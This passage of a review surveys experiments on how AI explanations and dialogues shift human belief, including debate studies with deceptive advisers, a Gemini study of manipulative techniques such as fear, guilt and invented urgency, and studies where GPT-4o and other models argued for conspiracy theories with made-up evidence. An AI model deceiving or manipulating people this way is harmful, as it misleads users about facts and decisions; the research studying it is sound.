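In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links had a different effect from explanations. Adding links to a bare answer raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. When an explanation was already there, links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only 6 points, to almost the same level as for a bare wrong answer. When the answer was wrong, people who clicked a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't click. Some of that gap may reflect differences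 between people who click and people who don't, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked.

Quoting the evidence inside the explanation may offer similar protection without requiring a click. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which explanations quoted passages from the evidence and showed how they bore on the verdict. People who read these explanations followed wrong advice no more often than people who saw none. Earlier fact-checking studies, by contrast, had found that free-standing summaries could persuade people of wrong conclusions. Quoted passages give readers something to compare with the conclusion. A deceiver could still quote selectively. Participants were fairly alert to this, but they might not be with longer or more complicated documents.

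## How the effect differs between subjects and tasks

Quoted evidence helps only readers who have something to compare it with, and tasks differ a great deal in that respect. Someone who meets a false claim about a favourite football team can often reject it from memory, while someone choosing between two unfamiliar investment funds has little to go on except the AI's word. A deceptive advantage in one task may therefore be missing or reversed in another. Four features of a task seem most likely to matter:

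- *Prior knowledge* is how often people reach the right answer without advice.
- *Checkability* is how easily they can compare an explanation with something other than the AI, such as a source text or a calculation of their own.
- *A settled answer* is one that people who had all the facts would agree on. Where there is none, researchers cannot call an explanation honest or deceptive because of its conclusion, and have to compare methods of persuasion instead.
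- *Reasoning steps* are the inferences a reader must follow to get from the evidence to the conclusion.

### When people know little beforehand

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles with the aim of fooling fact-checkers, and half were true. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 ten Wikipedia passages for each claim and asked it whether the claim was true and why. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. Nobody had asked it to mislead, so the explanations for the other 22% were mistaken, not deceptive. Five groups of 16 people got different kinds of help, and their accuracy was as follows:

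| Help | Claims GPT-3.5 got right | Claims GPT-3.5 got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |

Correct explanations raised accuracy by 26 points and mistaken ones lowered it by 14. A ceiling effect cannot explain this difference, because the correct explanations had slightly less room to change people's answers. The gap is wider in log-odds, at 1.45 against 0.58. But each person saw only about four mistaken explanations, and given the published spreads, the difference between the two effects is little more than one standard error. The claims that got mistaken explanations were also not chosen at random. GPT-3.5 erred on 32% of claims when the passages lacked some of the necessary evidence, and on 20% when they contained all of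 it.

The group that saw explanations for both verdicts offers a more direct test, because GPT-3.5 argued for both the truth and the falsehood on every claim. Across all claims, these people were right about 69% of the time, compared with 59% for people without help. They therefore sided with the honest explanation more often than not. However, the deceptive explanation was sometimes weak. In 27% of the comments the researchers analysed, people said that both explanations led to the same answer.

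People have almost no prior knowledge to rely on when they answer questions about a story they have never seen. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges questioned a single adviser about a science-fiction story that only the adviser could read. The adviser was randomly assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer of two, and judges knew that the adviser might be lying. They could ask as many questions as they liked, though asking more slightly lowered their score, and the software marked genuine quotations from the story.

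GPT-4 was the adviser in 76 of these sessions. Judges chose the right answer 74% of the time when it argued honestly and 87% when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges of these stories usually began close to 50%, so GPT-4's deception moved them towards the truth. Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie exposes a dishonest adviser, while an honest adviser can never fully remove the judge's doubts.

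Human advisers, most of them competitive debaters, lied more convincingly. Judges accepted their false answers 40% of the time. If the advisers were honest in half of the 96 sessions, judges accepted their true answers about 88% of the time.

GPT-4's failure might mean that people resist deception when they can question an adviser about a text, or only that this model was bad at lying. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to suspect the second. The researchers used questions from the same collection, but had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 drafts of each argument and pick the one most likely to persuade. Their 21 human judges struggled when this adviser argued for the wrong answer. In tests with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, choosing from more drafts helped false answers more than true ones. The researchers suggest that training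 on human feedback had already made the model good at defending the truth, so selection improved its arguments more when it was defending a falsehood.

Honest advice helped human judges more than dishonest advice hurt them. Judges with a single adviser were right 78% of the time, averaged equally over honest and dishonest advisers, while people with no help were right 60% of the time. From these scores, dishonest advice can have lowered accuracy by at most about 4 points on average. If judges were always right with an honest adviser, they must have been right 56% of the time with a dishonest one to average 78%. Honest advice would then have raised accuracy by 40 points, and dishonest advice would have lowered it by 4. Any lower score with honest advisers implies a higher score with dishonest ones, and so a smaller loss. The limit is approximate because the unaided score came from a different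 set of questions.

### When the evidence is within reach

In the fact-checking experiment, people who read only the Wikipedia passages correctly judged 54% of the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong, compared with 35% for people who read only its explanations. The passage readers also spent two and a half minutes on each claim, while the explanation readers spent one. People who read both scored 43% on the same claims, although they spent at least as long as people who read only the passages. The 11-point difference between these two groups could be chance, but there is no sign that having the evidence cancels the effect of a wrong explanation.

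People can spot some errors without outside evidence. One true claim stated that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and that his grave is in New York. GPT-3.5 labelled the claim false but gave an explanation that confirmed both facts, and a participant noticed the contradiction. Such contradictions accounted for 41% of the cases in which people with only an explanation correctly overruled it. Another claim falsely ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins, when he was fifth. The explanation supporting that claim repeated the error, so only someone who knew the ranking or looked it up could have caught it.

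A dishonest adviser can also withhold the decisive evidence. Khan and colleagues reviewed the sessions in which human judges chose the wrong answer after talking to a single adviser. In 74% of them, the judge failed to get the key evidence from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. Often that adviser quoted the story accurately but selectively, which is a form of paltering. Genuine quotations still helped overall. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo did worse when advisers could give arguments without quotations, and best when they could give quotations without arguments.

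An opponent who argues the other side can do some of the checking for the reader. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, human judges were right 88% of the time when two copies of the model argued for opposite answers, 10 percentage points higher than with a single adviser. Judges were also more accurate when the debating models were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. Michael and colleagues found a similar 10-point benefit from debate between humans but none from debate between copies of GPT-4, which seldom answered each other's arguments well.

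The same contrast appears with COVID-19, a subject on which people have firm opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. When people with mainstream views were wrong about a claim and stayed wrong, their confidence rose by 20.0% after talking to a single adviser and by 9.9% after a debate.

### When people already know the subject

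Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, showed 697 people true and false tweets by GPT-3 and by real Twitter users. They were mainly concerned with misinformation that threatens public health. Participants recognised most of the false tweets from both sources. The average recognition score was 0.92 for false tweets by humans and 0.89 for those by GPT-3, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, which summarises the experiment.

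The difference between GPT-3's tweets and human ones is statistically significant but small. Spitale and colleagues also found GPT-3's accurate tweets easier to understand than human ones, so the model did better than human writers with both true and false tweets. Because participants rated each tweet without first stating their beliefs, the experiment cannot show whether true or false messages changed more minds.

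Wrong advice can badly affect even doctors, who know far more about their subject than most people in these experiments, as the biased diagnostic models did in the earlier study of pneumonia and heart failure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. Each suggestion was a category on a standard scale. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

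| Experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so different starting points do not explain why wrong suggestions lowered the most experienced group's score by 37 points and the least experienced group's by 60. Experience seems to have given real but inadequate protection.

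A chatbot's advice usually comes with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which researchers in Pakistan compared physicians given erroneous recommendations from a language model with physicians given error-free ones. The physicians could choose whether to consult the model. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and its registry entry on Syfrah lists the model as ChatGPT-4o and the target enrolment as 44 participants.

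AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports what appear to be the results. Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those given advice with errors scored about 14 points lower. Their first-choice diagnoses were also less accurate, by 18.3 points. Both groups had AI advice and only its quality differed, although the newsletter attributes the drop to "AI exposure".

The 14-point difference between good and bad advice combines the help physicians lost when the advice was wrong with any harm wrong advice did compared with no advice. A group working alone would have separated these effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that had an unaided baseline. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions about ten times as likely, presumably measured in odds, and incorrect advice pushed accuracy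 significantly below the baseline. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

None of these medical studies shows that deception persuades doctors better than honesty. They tested wrong advice that nobody had optimised to be convincing.

### Where there is no settled answer

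Many of the decisions people discuss with a chatbot have no correct answer to look up. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a national policy, divided money between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious.

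Gemini then argued for one side without revealing that this was its goal. For some participants, the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. For others they told it not to deceive or make up facts. A third group read cards that favoured one side. Among people who had started on the opposite side, the following shares switched:

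| Subject | Cards | Gemini, told not to deceive | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

These percentages come from the published counts and odds ratios. The last two columns compare ways of arguing for the same conclusions, so they measure how much manipulation adds to persuasion rather than the effect of falsehood. Manipulation added about 3 percentage points on policy and finance, which could easily be due to chance, and 14 points on health, which is more than four standard errors from zero.

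Manipulation could work unusually well on health, but the non-deceptive version of Gemini was also unusually weak there, persuading fewer people than the cards did. Participants rated its knowledge of health at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the manipulative version and at least 4 for both versions on policy and finance. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training on health topics made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions, which left it repetitive and dull. If so, part of the 14-point gap comes from what this model would say about supplements rather than from how people respond to manipulation.

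The gap also shrank when people had to give something up. About 11% of participants gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 10% after talking to the other version. The difference was 0 percentage points on policy and 2 on finance.

In the policy conversations, an automated judge found at least one manipulative technique in 30% of Gemini's messages when researchers had told it to use such techniques, and in 9% when they had not. People changed their beliefs less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it attacked an out-group or tried to make them distrust their sources of information. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

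### Long arguments, law and code

An argument for a false conclusion must contain an error, and a single error is harder to find when the argument has more steps. Suppose one step is false and a reader has time to check three steps, chosen at random. The reader will find the error 75% of the time if the argument has four steps, but only 10% of the time if it has thirty. Long arguments should therefore help a deceiver, provided the deceiver can write one with only a single false step.

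Older models often could not argue persuasively for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues tried general examination questions and algebra problems before settling on stories. They found it very hard to get persuasive proofs of wrong answers, and models assigned to the wrong side often conceded or pointed out their own mistakes. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 seemed to lack the knowledge to build a persuasive case. These observations date from 2023 and concern only the quality of the arguments, since no human readers took part.

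Experiments with human readers suggest that newer models have overcome much of this difficulty. In the study by Jones and colleagues, where most questions were reasoning puzzles, GPT-5 persuaded people to abandon most of the right answers they had been confident in, although it was somewhat more persuasive when it argued for the truth. This may be partly because participants could often have worked out the answer themselves.

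None of these experiments used legal questions or computer code, so any prediction about them has to rest on the features of the task. A programmer can often check code easily by running it, although a test may miss a flaw that appears only in rare conditions. A legal question can resemble the story task, because an adviser may choose what to quote from a long source that the reader has not seen in full. Legal questions may also have no settled answer.

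### How much the subject explains

The table below compares these results with three from earlier experiments. "Deception" means researchers had the AI argue for falsehoods, "error" means wrong advice with no attempt to make it persuasive, and "manipulation" refers to the technique, whatever the conclusion.

| Study and task | Participants | Model | Measure | Honest | False or manipulative | Type |
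|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues, headlines | 300 people | GPT-3 | Size of belief change, 1–5 scale | 0.39–0.54 | 0.68–0.94 | Deception |
| Schoenegger and colleagues, quiz | 354 people | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Change in accuracy | +12.2 points | −15.1 points | Deception |
| Jones and colleagues, mostly puzzles | 140 conversations | GPT-5 | Answers changed | 78% | 63% | Deception |
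| Si and colleagues, hard claims | 32 people | GPT-3.5 | Change in accuracy | +26 points | −14 points | Error |
| Michael and colleagues, stories | 76 sessions | GPT-4 | Acceptance rate | 74% | 13% | Deception |
| Khan and colleagues, stories | 21 judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Acceptance rate | 78–100% | 22–44% | Deception |
| Spitale and colleagues, tweets | 697 people | GPT-3 | Recognition of false tweets | No comparison | 0.89 (human-written: 0.92) | Deception |
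| Trial in Pakistan, diagnosis | 44 physicians (target) | GPT-4o | Accuracy | 84.9% | About 14 points lower | Error |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 27 radiologists | Simulated AI | Correct ratings | 80–82% | 20–46% | Error |
| Akbulut and colleagues, policy | 3,603 people | Gemini 3 Pro | Changed sides | 46% | 49% | Manipulation |
| Akbulut and colleagues, finance | 3,309 people | Gemini 3 Pro | Changed sides | 62% | 65% | Manipulation |
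| Akbulut and colleagues, health | 3,189 people | Gemini 3 Pro | Changed sides | 41% | 55% | Manipulation |

The ranges for Khan and colleagues follow from their 78% average, assuming judges did at least as well with honest advisers as with dishonest ones.

Most differences between rows are weak evidence about the effect of subject, because the model, the participants and the measure also differ. The two story experiments used similar questions, yet dishonest advice was almost ineffective in one and a real problem for judges in the other. The most likely reason is that the second kind of result came from advice selected as the most persuasive of 16 drafts. When Khan and colleagues gave human judges weaker models as advisers, the gap in accuracy between honest and dishonest advice shrank. The judges' experience also differed, since those in the earlier experiment learned the right answer after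 every session.

The results in the two medical rows differ just as widely. Radiologists lost between 37 and 60 points on the cases with wrong suggestions, while physicians in the trial lost about 14. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and the physicians could choose not to consult the AI.

There is better evidence that prior knowledge and the ability to check a claim matter, because researchers varied them within a single task. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced radiologists did on the same mammograms. Quiz takers resisted Claude's deceptive advice better on facts they might have known than on forecasts. In the fact-checking experiment, people judged the same claims with different evidence, and they made fewer mistakes with source passages than with a wrong explanation. The contrast between headlines and trivia is less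 informative, because participants may have differed in interest as well as knowledge.

Akbulut and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the subject, because they used one model and similar procedures in all three areas. They also found that Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones, in 22 of 24 comparisons, in how often they changed their beliefs or acted on them. A finance experiment on Indians and a politics experiment on Americans could therefore produce different results because of the participants' country rather than the subject.

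Even with the same subject and model, which side looks more persuasive can depend on the outcome measured. Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for truth in average belief in conspiracy theories, although arguments against a conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief. Arguments against a conspiracy also had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, while arguments for one had little effect.

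## Lasting belief change from truthful and false dialogue

In nearly all of these experiments, people gave their final answer within minutes of the AI's advice. How long a belief change lasts matters as well as its initial size, because a false belief that lasts for months does more damage than one that fades overnight. The longest follow-up comes from research on conspiracy theories in which an AI argued for the truth.

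### Talking believers out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each answer in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that summary from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only participants who had described an actual conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or higher.

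In the first experiment, a randomly chosen 60% of these believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers gave the model each person's reasons and rating, and instructed it to argue them out of the belief. The conversation had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies were often hundreds of words long. The other 40% talked with the model for three rounds about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone then rated the same statement again.

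The unrelated conversations served as a control for any fall in belief that would have happened anyway, for example through regression to the mean. Belief fell by about 1% of its starting level in that group, compared with 21% among people who discussed their theory. The difference was 16.8 points on the 100-point scale. A second experiment with a very similar procedure found a difference of 12.3 points.

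The study's best-known figure, a drop of about 20%, measures how far belief fell relative to its starting level, not how many people changed their minds. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Most believers became less certain but stayed at or above the midpoint.

The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months. At two months, average belief was within 0.03 points of its level just after the conversation (95% confidence interval of about ±2.3 points). About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. The second experiment had no such follow-up, so the two-month result comes from one sample of fewer than 800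 people.

The conversation also changed beliefs about subjects it had not covered. Average belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories fell by 3 points and was still 2.5 points below its starting level after two months. The effect on people's own theories was weaker, at about 6 points, among those who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

The researchers hired a professional fact-checker, who rated 127 of 128 claims by the AI as true, one as misleading and none as false. These claims were a small sample of the total, taken from example conversations on 11 kinds of conspiracy. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. Their belief did not fall significantly, but there were so few of them that the estimate ranges from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise.

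### A correction and several replications

In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. According to the notice, the researchers had found that their analysis did not apply the screening rules as the paper described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected files, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The correction cuts the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The researchers still report a drop of about 20% in conspiracy belief that lasted two months.

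New experiments test the results better than corrected files do. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Most of the other follow-up work involves members of the original team. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, applied the method to antisemitic theories. ADL, the anti-hate organisation that supported the study, describes the reduction in belief as durable.

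### Why truthful dialogue works

A conversation with an AI could change minds for reasons unrelated to evidence. People might defer to a machine that seems neutral, or respond to its patience and politeness. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested these possibilities by removing one feature of the conversation at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 believers talked to a GPT-4 model, with these results:

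| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly weaker than the original. It had about a third of the original effect, even though the AI still told people that their theory was false and used many more stories and metaphors. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the original effect. Apparent neutrality, friendliness and length are therefore not responsible for most of the persuasion, but any of them could still contribute a little.

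The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and 903 believers. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person, and 1.4 after an unrelated conversation. The tailored message had about four fifths of the effect of a conversation, so the chance to argue back seems to add little. This makes it easier to compare these studies with experiments in which people read one explanation.

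Knowing that they are talking to an AI also seems to make little difference to how much people change their beliefs. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found in an experiment with 955 people that the effect remained when participants thought the AI was human. In a pooled analysis of *Just the Facts* and the two 2024 experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but even those with low trust changed theirs by about 11 points.

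*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. Conversations that offered evidence tailored to each person's claim lowered their confidence in it more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect.

Facts are less persuasive when they do not address a person's own reasons. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Talking to a Gemini model lowered belief in conspiracy theories about each event by about 7 points, compared with an unrelated conversation. A list of 15 checked facts lowered it by only about 1 point. Dollman (2025) notes in *Debunkbot Analysis*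 that earlier research on corrections had to rely mostly on fixed texts like this list. That may be one reason its effects were modest.

The 7-point effects are smaller than those for older conspiracy theories, perhaps because the AI had fewer facts to use. But the two effects were almost equal, even though much more was known about Kirk's killer than about the man who shot at Trump. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly claimed that he had not been murdered. Researchers who ask an AI to tell the truth can therefore get mistaken explanations, particularly about recent events.

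These studies compared arguments with and without evidence, and in nearly all of them the AI argued for the truth. They show that people respond to what looks like evidence. To learn whether the evidence has to be true, researchers needed to have an AI argue for the conspiracy.

### Arguing for a conspiracy as well as against it

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each named a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments they told it that it could invent evidence. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, so most arguments for the theories were deceptive explanations and most arguments against them were honest ones.

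One participant's rating for the theory that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 during a conversation in which GPT-4o endorsed the theory and supplied made-up evidence.

That is an extreme case. The average shifts, in points on the same scale, were:

| AI model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
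| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

OpenAI's usual safeguards made almost no difference to GPT-4o's behavior. The standard version tried to promote the conspiracy in 97% of conversations, the same share as the version whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Neither version was significantly more persuasive when arguing for the conspiracy than when arguing against it.

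The three newer models in the table differ more. Deception was more persuasive by about 6 points with Claude, and truth was more persuasive by about 9 points with Gemini. Judging by the published confidence intervals, each gap is a little over two standard errors from zero. Averaged over the three models, the shifts are almost identical, at 20.1 points toward the conspiracy and 20.3 points away from it. A study that tested only Claude or only Gemini might therefore have reported an advantage that depended on the model it chose.

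By contrast, GPT-5.2, the fourth model in that experiment, promoted a conspiracy in only 21% of the conversations in which the researchers told it to. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and average belief fell by 14 points.

Average belief change can be equal even when the patterns of change differ. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, arguments against a conspiracy moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguments for one moved 7% that far but produced more small shifts. Costello and colleagues interpret this to mean that arguments for a conspiracy led many people to think the theory might have something to it, while arguments against one led fewer people to reject it more completely.

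Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations persuade because they are novel, and the experiments also bear on this idea. People who talked to the unrestricted GPT-4o rated how much new information it gave them on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 6.2 when it argued for the conspiracy and 5.1 when it argued against. They also rated its arguments for the conspiracy as slightly stronger. The false arguments therefore seemed more novel, but they did not change average belief significantly more than the honest ones.

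### Telling the AI to use only accurate claims

In the third experiment, the researchers removed the permission to invent evidence and told standard GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The automated fact-check rated 6% of its claims in favor of conspiracies as false, down from 23%. Arguments for a conspiracy raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. Arguments against a conspiracy lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before.

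The instruction weakened deception in two ways. In 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a conspiracy, it did not try, and often ended up arguing the other side. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory and belief rose by nearly 8 points, only 64% of the rise standard GPT-4o had produced without the instruction. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall reduction largely to non-compliance. By their own figures, however, weaker arguments appear to account for roughly 4 of the 7 lost points and non-compliance for the other 3.

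This comparison is not randomised, because the researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment. Participants in the experiment with the accuracy instruction averaged 48 years old, compared with about 59 in the two earlier experiments. But within the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the conspiracy, and arguments against it had more than twice the effect of arguments for it.

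A company could add such an instruction to its own chatbot at almost no cost. Someone trying to deceive people would leave it out, so it protects users only if deceivers cannot reach them through a model without it. GPT-5.2 gave similar protection even though its instructions allowed it to lie, which suggests that developers can build the constraint into a model.

### What a correction does after deception

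Everyone who had heard arguments for a conspiracy received a correction before leaving. They first read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed they understood that they had probably seen false claims. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which was given the whole earlier conversation and told to rebut each false claim. Afterwards they rated the theory a third time.

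In the first experiment, average belief had risen from 55 to about 69, and the correction lowered it to about 49, 6 points below its level before the deception. In the second experiment, average belief ended 3 points below its starting level. The participant whose belief about aircraft trails had reached 99 finished at 10.

The correction more than reversed the effect of the deception, but it did not lower belief as much as an honest conversation did. In the first experiment, people who heard only arguments against their theory finished at about 43, 6 points lower than people who were deceived and then corrected. In the second experiment, the gap was nearly 10 points. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, which had the correcting AI rebut particular claims rather than make the full case against the theory. Some of the deception's effect may also have persisted after the correction.

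These corrections took place in unusually good conditions. They came straight after the false claims, they addressed each one, and participants already knew that the AI had probably misled them. The notice may explain much of their effect, because it gave people a reason to discount everything the first AI had written. Some participants may also have lowered their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it. Someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot at home will usually get no such notice, and any correction may come weeks later from a source with no access to the conversation.

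The fourth experiment offers some reassurance that corrections don't undermine true beliefs. People who had heard arguments against a conspiracy also went through the correcting conversation, and their belief in the conspiracy did not rise again.

### Whether the two sets of findings conflict

The 2024 study is often taken as evidence that AI favours the truth, and the 2026 experiments as evidence that it does not. They asked different questions:

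| | Believers, 2024 | Undecided people, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 50 or higher | Between 25 and 75, average 55 |
| Side the AI took | Against the conspiracy | For or against |
| Typical conversation | 8 minutes | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Comparison group | Unrelated conversation | The opposite argument |
| Last rating | Two months later | Same session |

The 2024 study shows that truthful arguments can change strong beliefs for a long time, but it had no deceptive condition, so it could not compare truthful arguments with deceptive ones. The 2026 experiments show that false arguments can change weak beliefs about as much as true ones, at least at first. The two findings are compatible, and both fit the evidence in *Just the Facts* that people respond to specific, relevant claims. Few people can check whether those claims are true during a conversation.

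Different starting beliefs make the effect sizes harder to compare. In log-odds calculated from the published averages, truthful GPT-4o arguments moved undecided people by about 0.5, and deceptive arguments moved them by about 0.6. The truthful conversations in *Just the Facts* moved believers, who started at about 80, by 0.6 and 0.8. These rough figures come from different models and samples, but they show no sign that committed believers resisted evidence more than undecided people did.

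The conversations lasted about equally long, so length of exposure probably explains little of the difference between the two lines of work. It could matter more in comparisons with the headline experiment, where each explanation was only a few sentences long, too short for an honest adviser to answer a reader's particular doubts.

Truth did have a clear advantage in the mock social media posts from the fourth experiment. After arguments against the conspiracy, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After arguments for it, that share rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, though this rise could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately suspect.

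### How long false beliefs have been followed

Researchers have measured the effect of truthful dialogue on the belief discussed two months after the conversation. When an AI created beliefs by arguing for a conspiracy, they took the last measurement before the correction immediately after the conversation. Neither these studies nor the headline and quiz experiments show whether a deceptive explanation still influences people the next day.

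Ethical rules make it hard to measure how long the effects of deception last. Researchers who persuade participants of a harmful falsehood must correct it before they leave, so any later survey measures the combined effect of the deception and the correction. The 2024 study did not have this problem because its debriefing explained the limits of generative AI without retracting the truthful arguments. The researchers could therefore follow up two months later and measure how much of the arguments' effect remained.

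There are reasons to expect false beliefs to last. Costello and colleagues take the durability of their 2024 result as a sign that people had thought the arguments through, and people can think through false evidence too. In the first of the 2026 experiments, arguments for one conspiracy theory also raised belief in others, just as arguments against one lowered belief in others. But a person who has adopted a false belief may later see evidence against it, while someone who has given one up will more often see evidence that they were right to do so. How often either happens depends on what they read and whom they talk to.

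Even truthful persuasion may not last in undecided people. The two-month result comes from believers who had already thought about their theory and could list evidence for it. Someone who has never had a firm opinion might be persuaded more easily in a conversation and revert more easily afterwards.

Lasting effects were more mixed in the studies of unfolding events, whose follow-ups asked about new events rather than the original belief. Two months after discussing the first attempt on Trump's life, people had about half the control group's odds of thinking that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. About a month after discussing Kirk's assassination, people were no less likely than others to see a conspiracy behind a shooting at a Michigan church. Their belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer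 statistically significant when Costello and colleagues adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

Researchers could learn more about how long the effects of deception last without leaving people misinformed about anything important. They could use harmless falsehoods about invented subjects, like the fictitious food supplements in the Google DeepMind study, and delay the debriefing by a week if an ethics committee agreed. They could also contact corrected participants a few months later and compare them with people who had heard only honest arguments, to see whether the deception had a lasting effect or the correction wore off. Finally, they could have the AI argue truthfully for real conspiracies that people doubt, such as MK-Ultra, to test whether it can strengthen a belief as durably as it can weaken one.

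## Whether freedom to invent facts helps a persuader

When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly any worse at arguing against them. This seems to support the most common explanation for a deceptive advantage. A persuader who is free to invent facts can use every argument an honest persuader can, plus false ones, so the best deceptive case should be at least as strong as the best honest one. The opposite view is that true conclusions have more and better evidence behind them. Jones and colleagues took this view in their registered hypotheses, predicting that persuaders would succeed more often when arguing for the truth.

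### The argument and its premises

For a single conclusion, the argument from freedom to invent is close to a mathematical truth. Let H be the set of honest arguments for the conclusion, D the larger set available to someone who may also make things up, and s(a) the belief shift that argument a produces. Since D contains everything in H,

max s(a) over D ≥ max s(a) over H.

A persuader who is free to invent facts can still use every true argument, so the best argument available to it is at least as persuasive as an honest persuader's. But it still has to find that argument. A language model allowed to invent facts might replace a strong real statistic with a weaker made-up one, or choose a falsehood that the reader recognises.

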